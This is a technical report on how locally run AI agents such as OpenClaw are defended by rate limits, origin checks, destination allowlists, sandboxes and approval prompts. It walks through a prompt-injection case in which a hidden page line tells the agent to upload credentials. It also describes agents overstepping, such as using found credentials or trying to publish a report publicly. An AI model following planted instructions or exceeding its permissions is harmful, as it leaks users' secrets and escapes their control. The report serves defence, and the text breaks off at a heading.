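# Rate limiting, origin validation and shell-command approval as defences for locally deployed AI agents

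## What a locally run agent can do and who might misuse it

A locally deployed AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the user's computer carries them out with the user's permissions. An action may be to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), read a file, open a web page or send a message. This report covers three defences. Rate limiting caps how many attempts or actions the program accepts in a given time. Origin validation accepts a connection only if the web page that opened it comes from a listed site. Shell-command approval asks a person to allow or deny a proposed command before it runs.

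OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent of this kind. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro, are aimed mainly at programmers, while OpenClaw is a general assistant that people talk to through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in late 2025. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its current name, it was first called "WhatsApp Relay", then Clawd (also Clawdbot) until Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun on Claude, and then briefly Moltbot in January 2026. Articles from that winter use the older names for the same program. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), a study of 470 security advisories, reports that the project had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of the last renaming, when it had no mature process for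 handling reports of flaws.

### One request through OpenClaw

When a user messages the agent on Telegram, an adapter for that platform receives the message and checks the sender against an allowlist, a list of what the program permits without asking. This allowlist contains people, but others contain commands or network addresses. On most channels, a sender who isn't on the list gets a short pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the code. OpenClaw's documentation says that, by default, a code expires after an hour and a channel holds at most three pending requests.

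The adapter passes the message to the gateway, the local server that accepts connections, checks credentials and relays requests between the user, the model and the machine. On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on loopback, a network address (localhost, or 127.0.0.1) that only programs on the same machine can reach. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, container images (packaged copies of the software for servers) are an exception because they listen on an exposed address by default, so they need a credential check.

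The desktop app, the command-line client and the web control page also connect to the gateway, using WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the handshake. The client's first message must be a request to connect, and the gateway closes the connection if it receives anything else. In the usual configuration, the client presents either a password or a token, which is a long random string used like a password. It also identifies its device and signs a random challenge from the gateway. The owner must approve a new device, although the gateway can automatically approve one that connects directly over loopback. Local clients must still pass the credential check, and OpenClaw's set-up procedure generates a token even for a gateway that only listens on loopback.

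The agent runtime, the component that runs the model's working loop, then assembles the text the model will read: standing instructions, the text of any installed skills (add-on instruction files), the conversation so far and the new message. It sends this text to a language model, which often runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. "Local" refers to where the agent acts, and the model itself may run anywhere.

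The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the web-fetching tool and an address. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* explains that the runtime checks the format of the arguments, runs the tool, and feeds the result back to the model. The format check does not assess whether the request is a good idea. The loop continues until the model writes a final reply, and by default a single attempt can last up to 48 hours, so the agent can take many actions with nobody watching.

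File reads and web fetches run inside the runtime, but a shell command goes through the gateway to what Suwansathit and colleagues call the local execution environment, where the program checks the command against an allowlist, checks whether a person has approved it, and only then runs it. If the owner has set up a sandbox, the command runs in a container isolated from the rest of the machine. Otherwise it runs in the computer's ordinary shell, with full access to files and processes.

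By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the gateway's host without a sandbox or approval prompts. An owner who wants approval prompts has to switch them on. *Exec tool*, OpenClaw's reference page for shell commands, and *The trust boundary* both describe these defaults. A diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels the sandbox as the default, but the reference page is the better guide because it defines the setting.

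The agent runs with the user's permissions, so the operating system treats its commands as if the user had typed them. They can read, change or delete anything the user can. Removing the agent's file-writing tools does not make it read-only, because shell commands can also write files. OpenClaw also stores its own secrets on the same disk, including logins for messaging accounts, keys for model providers and transcripts of past sessions.

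### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a web page, file or message so that a model reading it follows them. It works because the user's request and outside content reach the model as text in the same input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which carries authority. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, which helps, but the model can still follow instructions inside the markers.

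OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, an attacker's instructions can still reach it through the search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs it reads.

OpenClaw cites a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 attacks over 41 scenarios, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. OpenClaw also cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences when human attackers adapt to those defences. A low average over many attempts is therefore little reassurance if the attacker can rewrite the page after each failure. OpenClaw advises treating a strong model as the first and cheapest layer of defence, and protecting anything the owner could not bear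 to lose with controls that do not depend on the model's judgement.

### Two attackers

An outsider starts with no access to the agent and tries to gain it. An attack might come from someone on the network guessing the gateway's password, a stranger messaging the agent's Telegram account, or a web page. The user's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway and executes code from every site the user visits, so a web page may be able to reach even a gateway that accepts only loopback connections. The defences against outsiders are the token, device pairing, the sender allowlist, origin validation, and a rate limit on failed logins. An outsider who gets past them gains broad access, because the gateway trusts an authenticated operator and connects to every other component.

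A manipulated agent is one steered by instructions that someone other than its user placed in what it reads. The software is genuine, the gateway has correctly authenticated the user, and the harmful tool call travels the same route as a useful one. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the runtime "has no basis to distinguish" such a call from behaviour the operator intended. Origin validation and limits on failed logins do not help, because the agent is already connected and nobody is trying to log in. Controls applied between the model's proposal and its effect can still help. These include an approval prompt and a destination check, which compares the address an agent is about to contact with a list of permitted addresses. A sandbox limits what a command can touch, and a cap on the number of actions limits how much damage the agent can do in an hour.

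The two cases can overlap. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes how a manipulated agent could weaken the gateway's security configuration because the list of protected settings was incomplete.

OpenClaw's maintainers appear to worry more about someone manipulating the agent than about someone gaining access to it. In their threat model, they class direct prompt injection as an execution threat and rate it highly likely and critical in impact, which puts it in the top priority class. They rate two of the three initial-access threats as unlikely and the third as moderately likely. These ratings are based on judgement, not incident counts, but they fit the architecture, because a default installation reads a great deal from the network and exposes little to it.

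An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, only one of which is prompt injection. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a credential it found. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, as when it takes a shared resource for a disposable test copy. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own; Anthropic tests for this but had not seen it in practice when it wrote the post. In these three cases the agent already has access to the system, so checks on incoming connections don't help. Anthropic's approach to all four is to block the dangerous action, whatever its cause.

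### One trusted operator per gateway

OpenClaw designed its security around a personal assistant with one trusted operator. An earlier OpenClaw guide described one trusted operator boundary per gateway. The current *Security trust model* widens this slightly to "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its powers, so people who do not trust one another should run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

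Within that boundary, OpenClaw's defences have an order of priority. The owner first decides who can talk to the agent, then where it may act and which tools it may use. The model comes last, and the owner should assume that someone can manipulate it and limit the damage this could cause.

The same rule determines what OpenClaw's maintainers count as a vulnerability. They normally close a report of prompt injection without action unless the reporter also shows a way around a policy, a credential check or a sandbox. On a default installation, an agent that follows instructions on a web page and runs a destructive command has bypassed none of these, so by OpenClaw's definition the software worked as designed, even if the user was badly harmed.

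OpenClaw similarly defends the absence of approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a trusted operator. Leaving them out also has a practical benefit, since constant prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering many harmless ones. But trust in the operator is a poor reason to trust the model, which OpenClaw itself tells owners to assume can be manipulated. The default settings strictly limit who may connect but place few limits on what the agent may do once it is running.

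### A page with a hidden instruction

A user asks the agent, over Telegram, to summarise a web page. The page's author has added a line in the same colour as the background, so human visitors will not notice it but a program can read it. In that line, the author instructs any AI system reading the page to upload a file of account credentials from the user's home folder to a server the author controls.

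The adapter finds the user on its allowlist and passes the request on. The model proposes fetching the page, as the task requires, and the runtime fetches it, marks the text as external and hands it to the model. The model's input now contains two requests, one from the user and one from the page's author. If the model acts on the second, its next tool calls will read the file and send its contents over the network. The agent can do both, and the user might well ask for them on another day.

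OpenClaw lists this sequence as one of its critical attack chains and calls it "indirect injection via fetched content". The user is still waiting for a summary and has so far seen nothing unusual.

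## Checking which web page is connecting

The attack from that page came through what the agent read. A web page can also try to connect to the gateway itself, even if the gateway listens only on loopback.

### Why loopback does not keep websites out

A script on a web page connects to 127.0.0.1 through the user's own browser, so the connection reaches the gateway from a local client.

FOSDEM's *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, the summary of a conference talk, describes how researchers found in June 2025 that tracking scripts from Meta and Yandex used localhost to follow millions of Android users across the web. OpenClaw had a related flaw in the service it uses to control a browser. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, the service listened only on loopback, but versions before 2026.2.14 accepted requests from any website, so a hostile page could open tabs or change cookies and stored data.

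Browsers separate websites from one another mainly through the same-origin policy. An origin consists of a scheme (http or https), a host and a port, and two addresses share an origin only if all three match. NATS's *Browsers and origins*, documentation for a messaging system, notes that an address with no port means port 80 for http and 443 for https, so the same dashboard served on port 8443 has a different origin. The policy stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data, but the script can still send many kinds of request, which is enough to do harm if the request changes something.

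The same-origin policy does not cover WebSockets. A script can ask the browser to open a WebSocket to any address, and if the server accepts, the script can send and read data until the connection closes. The server has to decide which pages to accept, using the Origin header that the browser sends.

### How the gateway decides

A WebSocket begins as an ordinary web request, and OpenClaw's gateway checks it in four steps.

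1. The browser fills in two headers. Host holds the name and port that the browser is contacting, and Origin holds the origin of the page whose script asked for the connection. The script cannot alter either one.
2. The gateway treats any connection that carries an Origin header as coming from a browser. OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* classes a malicious page in a local browser as "still an untrusted client", so arriving over loopback earns it no exemption.
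3. The gateway refuses an Origin that is malformed or consists of the word "null", which browsers send for pages without a usable origin, such as some sandboxed frames.
4. The gateway compares the Origin with what it permits. It accepts a page whose origin is on the configured list. It also accepts a page that came from the same host and port as the gateway, if that host is a loopback or private address. A page from a different loopback port, such as a developer's test server, passes if the connection comes from the same machine. The gateway refuses everything else.

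A page that passes must still get through the credential and device checks.

OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes a setting named `allowedOrigins`, where the owner can list the web addresses allowed to connect. If the owner leaves the setting out, the gateway uses its own public web address, if one is configured. An explicit list replaces that default, even if the list is empty. Private addresses that pass without being listed include those on home and office networks, names ending in .local, and addresses on Tailscale, a private networking service.

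An owner can also put an asterisk in the list. OpenClaw's *Build and develop* warns that this admits any website and does not mean "match whatever host I am using". An owner can easily misread it that way and switch the defence off by mistake.

### Three connections

OpenClaw's *Control UI* gives the usual address of the agent's own control page as http://127.0.0.1:18789/. The gateway serves this page and accepts WebSockets on the same port, so when the user opens the page, the browser sends an Origin of http://127.0.0.1:18789 and a Host of 127.0.0.1:18789. The gateway accepts the page because the two match and the address is loopback, then checks the token. If the user types "localhost" instead, both headers change and the result is the same.

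Suppose the user has an unfamiliar website open in another tab, and a script there opens a WebSocket to the same port. The Host header is still 127.0.0.1:18789, but the Origin is, for example, https://unknown.example. This origin matches neither the gateway's address nor any loopback address, and it is not on the list, so the gateway refuses the connection with the message "origin not allowed". One of OpenClaw's automated tests, *server.auth.browser hardening.test*, checks that the gateway refuses such a site even if it presents the correct token.

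A website seldom knows the token, so the origin check matters most when something other than the page supplies the credential. Some owners, for example, put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway to log users in and confirm their identity to it. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* records that, before version 2026.3.11, the gateway skipped the origin check for some connections that came through such a proxy. A hostile page could inherit the user's identity from the proxy, gain administrator access and read the configuration. The commit that fixed this, OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): enforce browser origin check regardless of proxy headers*, attributes the gap to a check that ran unconditionally only for the control page and the web chat. The gateway now applies the check to every connection from a browser.

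The third connection comes from OpenClaw's command-line client. The client is not a browser and sends no Origin header, so the gateway skips the origin check and relies on the credentials. One Go package on pkg.go.dev also allows requests without an Origin header because, according to its documentation, command-line tools don't send one.

According to that package's documentation, browsers also omit the Origin header on some ordinary requests, such as those that load an image or a script. A server that assumes every request without the header comes from a local tool will therefore accept some requests from web pages. To catch these, the package also checks Sec-Fetch-Site, a browser header that marks requests from one site to another. OpenClaw's fix for its browser-control service uses the same header. WebSockets do not have this problem, because browsers always send an Origin header when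 they open one.

### DNS rebinding

Older accounts of OpenClaw still describe a simpler version of this check, from the commit *fix: harden control ui framing + ws origin*. Unless the owner had set a list of allowed origins, the gateway accepted any page whose origin matched the gateway's own address. It took that address from the Host header, so DNS rebinding defeats the comparison.

DNS translates names such as unknown.example into numerical addresses. The owner of a name can change its address at any time. In a rebinding attack, the name first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a page. The attacker then changes the name's address to 127.0.0.1. When the page next contacts its own site, the browser connects to the user's machine instead.

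The browser treats the requests as same-origin because the scheme, hostname and port are unchanged, so the same-origin policy lets the script read the responses. The Origin and Host headers also match, because both contain the attacker's hostname. A server that checks only whether they match will accept the page.

A server can defend against rebinding by comparing the request's headers with a fixed list of its own names. A service on loopback should expect a Host of localhost or 127.0.0.1, and any other name is a sign of rebinding. Checking Origin against a fixed list also catches the attack, but only on requests that include an Origin header. Browsers usually omit it when a page fetches data from its own site, and after rebinding the browser treats the local service as part of the page's own site. Every request has a Host header, so a server that answers ordinary web requests needs to check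 Host as well as Origin.

OpenClaw changed its default accordingly in the commit *feat(gateway)!: require explicit non-loopback control-ui origins*, which requires a list of allowed origins for a control page served beyond loopback and describes the old behaviour as a "DNS rebinding hardening downgrade". The current rules relax this for private addresses, where a match between Origin and Host is still enough. This exception does not cover an attacker's public domain name, so a rebinding page fails. Owners can restore the old comparison for all hosts with a setting whose name begins with "dangerouslyAllow", which OpenClaw's security audit flags when it is on.

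### What the Model Context Protocol requires

An agent often depends on other local servers besides the gateway. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and many people run MCP servers on their own machines. A website that reaches one of these servers can use its tools without going through the agent.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the rules for servers that communicate over HTTP, says that a server must validate the Origin header on every incoming connection and respond with error 403 ("forbidden") if the header is present and invalid. A local server should also listen only on localhost, and every server should authenticate its clients. In technical standards, "must" is binding and "should" permits exceptions for good reason, so a server can comply with the specification and still accept any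 program on the machine without a password.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol already required servers to validate the Origin header, and the November 2025 revision added the requirement to reject invalid origins with a 403 response. These rules don't mention the Host header, and a request with no Origin doesn't break them. The 2026 revision narrows that gap indirectly, because it has servers accept only POST requests, and browsers attach an Origin to POST requests from web pages.

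Software libraries have been slow to implement the rule. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559* reports that the official MCP library for Rust did not validate the Host header before version 1.4.0, so a public website could use rebinding to reach a server on loopback. Mondoo's *GHSA-xw59-hvm2-8pj6* explains that the official Go library had a protection but left it off by default; it is now on for servers that listen on localhost. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (August 2026) reports the same omission in a separate Go library, mcp-go, before version 0.56.0.

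These cases matter because most people who write an MCP server rely on a library for the connection and may never see the code that should do the check. A local server can avoid the problem by using "stdio" instead of the network. The agent then starts the server itself and exchanges text with it directly, so a browser has nothing to connect to. The Go flaw did not affect servers that use stdio.

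Strict checks can also reject legitimate clients. One Java MCP server refuses every Origin outside localhost. Quarkiverse's *Troubleshooting HTTP Connections*, a guide for that server, lists this check as the most common cause of a 403 error when a client connects by hostname or IP address. Someone in a hurry may fix the error by allowing every origin.

### Browsers now ask first

Until 2026, the server's own check was usually the only thing that could stop a website from connecting to a local WebSocket. Browser makers have since added a browser check called local network access. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference for web developers, explains that the browser sorts addresses into three groups: public, local (such as a home router) and loopback. The browser asks the user for permission when a public site contacts a local or loopback address, or when a local site contacts a loopback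 address. Such requests fail without a prompt if the page was loaded over an insecure connection.

That last rule should also stop much DNS rebinding. The browser classifies the IP address a domain name resolves to, whatever the name is, and rebinding pages usually have to use plain HTTP because the local service has no certificate for the attacker's domain.

The first test version of this protection, which Chrome for Developers (2025) announced in June 2025, did not cover WebSockets. The restrictions reached ordinary Chrome users in October 2025 with version 142, and *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) scheduled the extension to WebSockets for version 147. QZ, whose printing software depends on WebSocket connections, told its customers to expect the change from April 7, 2026. The prompt tells the user that a named site wants to "Access other apps and services on this device".

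Firefox followed that summer. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced the permission requirement, which CyberInsider reports became the default on desktop in Firefox 153 and extended to WebSockets in Firefox 154. The change also applies to Firefox for Android, according to Mozilla's record of it, filed by smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*.

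Safari is the main exception. Visualware, which makes network-testing software, wrote in spring 2026 that Chrome's rule also applied in Edge, Brave and Opera, which share Chrome's underlying code, but that Safari did not enforce such restrictions. The developers of Safari's engine had also not publicly indicated whether they supported Chrome's proposal.

The browser's prompt is a useful addition to the gateway's check but a poor replacement for it. It protects only people with a recent browser, and it leaves the decision to a user who may not know what is listening on the machine. Legitimate sites also trigger the prompt. In the discussion of Chrome's proposal, the engineer Hubert Chao put local WebSocket connections at roughly 0.1% in Chrome's usage figures, though sites checking for fraud probably inflate that number. A user who has learned to click "allow" for a printer may do the same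 for a hostile page, but the gateway would still check its list and refuse the connection.

### Local programs and manipulated agents

The Origin header is reliable only because browsers fill it in correctly. Any other program can omit it or set it to any value, including the address of the control page. The check therefore cannot distinguish OpenClaw's command-line client from malicious software on the same machine. The gateway has to rely on credentials for that, which works only while the malicious software cannot read them. OpenClaw's trust model treats a local program that holds the shared token as trusted and lets it issue internal commands without identifying a device.

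If the owner runs a simple forwarder that passes network traffic to the gateway without adding headers, a remote client connecting through it looks to the gateway like a program on the same machine. OpenClaw advises against relying on such a forwarder to protect remote access.

Even among web pages, the check identifies where a page came from but does not establish that its content is safe. An attacker who inserts a script into a listed site gains that site's origin. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes a similar problem with the gateway itself, which can serve small agent-written pages, called widgets, on the same port as the control page. The maintainers tell owners to treat widgets as untrusted in a normal browser and to keep them from sharing an origin with privileged pages.

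The origin check does not restrain a manipulated agent, because the agent is already connected. If the agent can run shell commands without a sandbox, it can also start a local program that contacts the gateway with no Origin header, using a token found on the disk. A page that passes the check can still try to guess passwords. Versions without the check let any website connect, which is how the ClawJacked attack began. The check also does not apply to connections in the other direction, such as the one in CVE-2026-25253, in which OpenClaw's own control page sent its token to an attacker's server.

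## Checking where the agent sends data

A destination check covers outgoing connections like the one in CVE-2026-25253. Before opening a connection, the program converts the requested address to a standard form and looks for it on a list of permitted addresses. If the address is not listed, the program raises an error and sends nothing. OpenClaw added such a check in February 2026, after two flaws that could expose the gateway's token.

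### Two flaws that exposed the token

OpenClaw's control page used to let a link set the gateway that the page connected to. When a user opened such a link, the page connected at once and sent the token it had saved from an earlier login. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an attacker only had to get a logged-in user to click a crafted link or visit a malicious site. The token then gave the attacker an operator's control over the gateway. Restricting the gateway to loopback did not help, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection.

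This flaw, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29 by requiring the user to confirm a new gateway address on the control page. That prevents a silent leak, but the user still has to notice that the address is wrong.

In CVE-2026-26322 (severity 7.6), some tools let the model name the gateway to contact in a tool call, and OpenClaw passed that address to its gateway client without checking it. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) describes the usual result as a failed connection attempt, although someone who could see the errors might learn which internal services were reachable. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the flaw more serious because the client sends its credentials while setting up the connection, so an attacker's server could capture the token from a single attempt.

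The advisory also notes that, in typical installations, only authenticated operators and trusted automation could make these tool calls. This restriction gives little protection when the agent reads web pages, because an instruction planted in a page can influence the arguments the model fills in.

### How OpenClaw checks a gateway address

Version 2026.2.14 fixed CVE-2026-26322. When a tool call names a gateway, OpenClaw now handles the address as follows.

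1. It builds the list of permitted addresses from its own configuration. The list contains the loopback forms, such as localhost and 127.0.0.1, with the port that the gateway uses. If the operator has configured a remote gateway, the list also contains that one address.
2. It splits the requested address into its parts. It refuses an address that uses the wrong protocol, contains login details or a query, or points to anything below the top level of the server.
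3. It puts the rest into a standard form and looks for a match on the list.
4. If it finds none, it raises an error before the client connects, so no credentials leave the machine.

The standard form matters because people can write the same address in several ways, such as with capital letters or a final slash. A check of the raw text would reject some of these harmless variants. A check of only the beginning of the text could also accept an address that starts with a trusted name but leads to a different host.

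Suppose the gateway uses its normal port, 18789. A tool call addressed to localhost passes on that port but fails on port 9000, because some other program may be listening there. An address at unknown.example fails on any port unless the operator has configured it as the remote gateway.

For some messages that the agent sends through the gateway, OpenClaw's developers made the program ignore any address in the request and use the configured gateway instead. This is safer than a list of allowed addresses when nobody needs to choose the address.

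The new check did not cover every feature. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published in July, reports that a feature for forwarding message actions could still send gateway credentials to a loopback address the model chose. The flaw is less severe, at 5.5, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.2. Suwansathit and colleagues found this pattern throughout the advisories they studied. OpenClaw tended to make trust decisions separately in each part of the code, so fixing one part left similar code elsewhere unprotected. A single check that every outgoing gateway connection had to pass would be easier to keep complete.

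### Changing a policy should need more authority

A stolen token also gave access to the approval settings, so an attacker could change which commands OpenClaw would run without approval. Suwansathit and colleagues trace this to an assumption that anyone who may run commands may also change the rules for running them. OpenClaw removed the approval settings from the route that carries ordinary commands, and Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a separate route with stricter requirements for changing them remotely.

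OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes how the gateway now divides authority. A client with the "write" scope can send messages and use tools, but needs the "admin" scope to change the configuration. The gateway checks some requests a second time. For example, a client with "write" can send a chat message, but if the message is a command to change the configuration, the gateway also requires "admin".

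Without that second check, a client can sometimes change a policy indirectly. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a chat command that let a client with only "write" access change the list of people allowed to message the agent. Version 2026.3.24 fixed this.

However, scopes would have done little to limit the damage from the theft of the shared token, because several of OpenClaw's web interfaces grant anyone holding that token the full default set of scopes, even if the client asks for fewer. Scopes are more useful for paired devices, whose tokens can have narrower powers.

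The agent also needs limits on what it can change. The list of protected settings mentioned earlier was incomplete because developers had added new settings without updating it. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of settings that the agent may change, mainly for prompts and the choice of model. Any setting that developers forget to list therefore stays protected.

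According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the agent's gateway tool can no longer write to the configuration. The agent must request most other lasting changes through a separate tool. In restricted runs a person must approve the request, but under the default setting, Full Access, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking. A manipulated agent on a default installation may therefore still be able to change some policies without anyone's approval.

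An agent with an unrestricted shell could also edit a configuration file directly. Coding agents use the operating system to guard against this. Claude Code's sandbox blocks shell commands from writing to its settings files, even in folders where they can otherwise write, and ordinary permission rules can't override the block. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only within the user's project.

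### Lists of permitted domains

OpenClaw's list of gateway addresses restricts only connections to a gateway. A shell command can contact any server on the internet unless something else limits it. The hidden instruction in the summarised web page was to upload data with such a command. Claude Code and Codex can limit these connections with lists of permitted domains.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from connecting directly to the network. They have to go through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to forward traffic. The proxy checks the hostname of each connection against a list of permitted domains, which is empty at first. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user when a command needs a new domain, and the user can allow it for the session or permanently. A strict setting blocks unlisted domains without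 prompting.

The user has to switch this sandbox on, and it covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A user who sets up a domain list may therefore think it covers more than it does.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter default for Codex, in which shell commands have no network access. A user who enables network access must also turn on a separate proxy to limit commands to a list of domains. Otherwise, commands can contact any server. In the proxy's list, a rule that blocks a domain overrides one that allows it. An entry for example.com does not cover its subdomains, which the user must include explicitly.

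OpenAI's (2026) internal policy for Codex allows expected domains, blocks some others, including a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This limits the number of approval prompts without giving the agent unrestricted internet access.

### Guards on internal addresses

An agent on the user's computer can reach services that an outsider cannot, such as a router's settings page, an office database or another program on loopback. An attacker who manipulates the agent may be able to send requests to these services through it, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

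A domain list does not fully prevent an agent from reaching internal addresses, because DNS rebinding can point a permitted name at one. A guard must therefore check the IP address as well as the name. Codex blocks loopback and private addresses by default, even when a permitted name resolves to one. Claude Code's proxy refuses a permitted name that resolves only to loopback or to the address where cloud providers give a machine its credentials. It accepts a permitted name that resolves to an ordinary private address, which keeps company intranets usable but protects them less. Claude Code versions before 2.1.284 lack this guard.

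OpenAI describes Codex's protection against DNS rebinding as a best-effort check. Codex looks up a name before it allows the connection, but the name's owner could change the address between the lookup and the connection. To close that gap completely, Codex would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises people who expect this kind of attack to add a firewall or another lower-level control.

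OpenClaw's browser tool has a similar guard. OpenClaw's documentation says that it blocks private and internal addresses unless the owner allows them. Earlier versions were less reliable:

- OSV's *GHSA-53vx-pmqw-863c* (2026), with a severity of 7.7, records that the default settings allowed the browser to visit private networks.
- OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* reports that the guard for the web-fetching tool overlooked several special-purpose ranges of addresses. Its severity is low.
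- GitLab's *CVE-2026-53812* (2026) describes a guard that checked direct visits to an address but missed some visits that began with an action on a page.

The last case is the hardest to prevent with a single check at the start, because a browser can move to a new address whenever someone clicks or a script runs. The guard therefore has to check each new address.

### When a permitted destination receives forbidden data

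A domain list controls where data goes but does not examine the data. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for leaks. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, gives the same warning about its own domain lists, because such sites carry content from many users. If the user in the earlier example permitted a code-sharing site, the page's author could ask the agent to upload the credentials there, and the list would not stop it. Even an approved recipient may receive data that the user meant to withhold. A study discussed under "What the approval prompt shows" examines this problem.

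When traffic is encrypted, the proxy normally sees the server's name but not the contents. Both companies note that a program may be able to disguise a connection to an unlisted server as one to a permitted server. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy has access to everything the agent sends.

A domain list cannot distinguish a public code repository from a private one with the same hostname. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it or proposes a change. A second model uses this information when deciding whether to allow or block the action.

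Anthropic gives an example from its own staff involving no attacker. Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the upload, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

Web addresses need a different solution because an address can contain private data. For example, a manipulated agent might add a document's title to a link, and the site's owner could read it in the server's records. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that users of the cloud version of Codex can restrict the types of web request as well as the domains. This helps to block uploads, but a request that only fetches a page can still leak data through its address.

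OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the full address. OpenAI keeps an index of public web pages, gathered without access to users' conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain one user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the link. This also avoids a weakness of trusted-site lists, since a link to a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. OpenAI limits its claim to leaks through the address because a public page can still contain harmful instructions.

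By default, an OpenClaw agent with access to the messaging tool can send information from one chat to another, including from a web chat to a Discord channel. The owner can confine messages to the current conversation with two settings, but these settings do not restrict what the agent does through the shell.

Another approach is to keep secrets away from the agent. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials, so the user has to list the files to protect. Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command then sees a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to servers that the user has chosen. Uploading the placeholder elsewhere does not reveal the credential. Masking protects only the credentials that the user has listed, and it requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which Anthropic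 still calls experimental.

### What a strict list breaks

Strict network limits also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database software cannot connect, even to a permitted server, because it does not use the proxy. Docker does not work in the sandbox, and some common command-line tools fail there on Macs.

The usual remedy is to run the affected command outside the sandbox, where the domain list does not apply. Anthropic notes that an exception for Git's network commands lets them contact any server. An exception for a script in the project folder is riskier, because the agent may be able to edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

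Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user normally sees a prompt, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. A user who once allowed a network tool for convenience may therefore have let Claude bypass the domain list. Users can turn off these retries, but more tasks will then fail.

Asking the user about each new site brings back approval fatigue, which is one of OpenAI's arguments against rigid lists of trusted sites. A list suits an agent that does the same kind of work every day and needs a few known servers, but works less well for a general assistant, because researching an unfamiliar topic may lead to dozens of new sites.

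Coding agents can avoid some of this conflict because they often need the network mainly to install software. The cloud version of Codex offers a ready-made list of common software sources. During set-up, its environment can use the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets the user supplied for set-up, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

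## Limiting how often something can be tried

Origin and destination checks apply to one connection at a time. A rate limit counts attempts over time, so it can stop an attacker who needs many tries, such as someone guessing the gateway's password. Some agents also count their own actions to limit how much a manipulated agent can delete or spend before somebody notices.

### Sliding windows and token buckets

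A sliding-window limit counts what happened in the most recent stretch of time. A server that allows 10 failed logins in 60 seconds works roughly like this:

1. It records the time of every failed login.
2. At each new failure, it discards records older than 60 seconds and counts the rest.
3. When the count reaches 10, it starts a lockout of, say, five minutes. Until the lockout ends, it refuses every attempt, even one with the right password.

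The window slides forward continuously. If the server instead reset its count at the start of every minute, an attacker could fit almost twice the allowed number of guesses into the few seconds around the reset.

A token bucket suits activity that comes in bursts. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a rate *r* until it is full. (These tokens are counters, unrelated to the tokens clients use to log in.) Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the program refuses the next action or makes it wait. If *b* is 5 and *r* is 15 a minute, an agent that has been idle can run five commands immediately, then one every four seconds.

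A lockout works well for logins because a legitimate user rarely fails ten times in a minute. It works less well for an agent's ordinary actions, because a short burst of useful work could trigger the lockout and stop the agent for minutes.

Both methods may allow too many guesses when several arrive together, because the server can check the count for two guesses before recording either failure. OpenClaw's gateway avoids this for Tailscale logins to its control page by processing failures from the same client one at a time.

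### OpenClaw's limits

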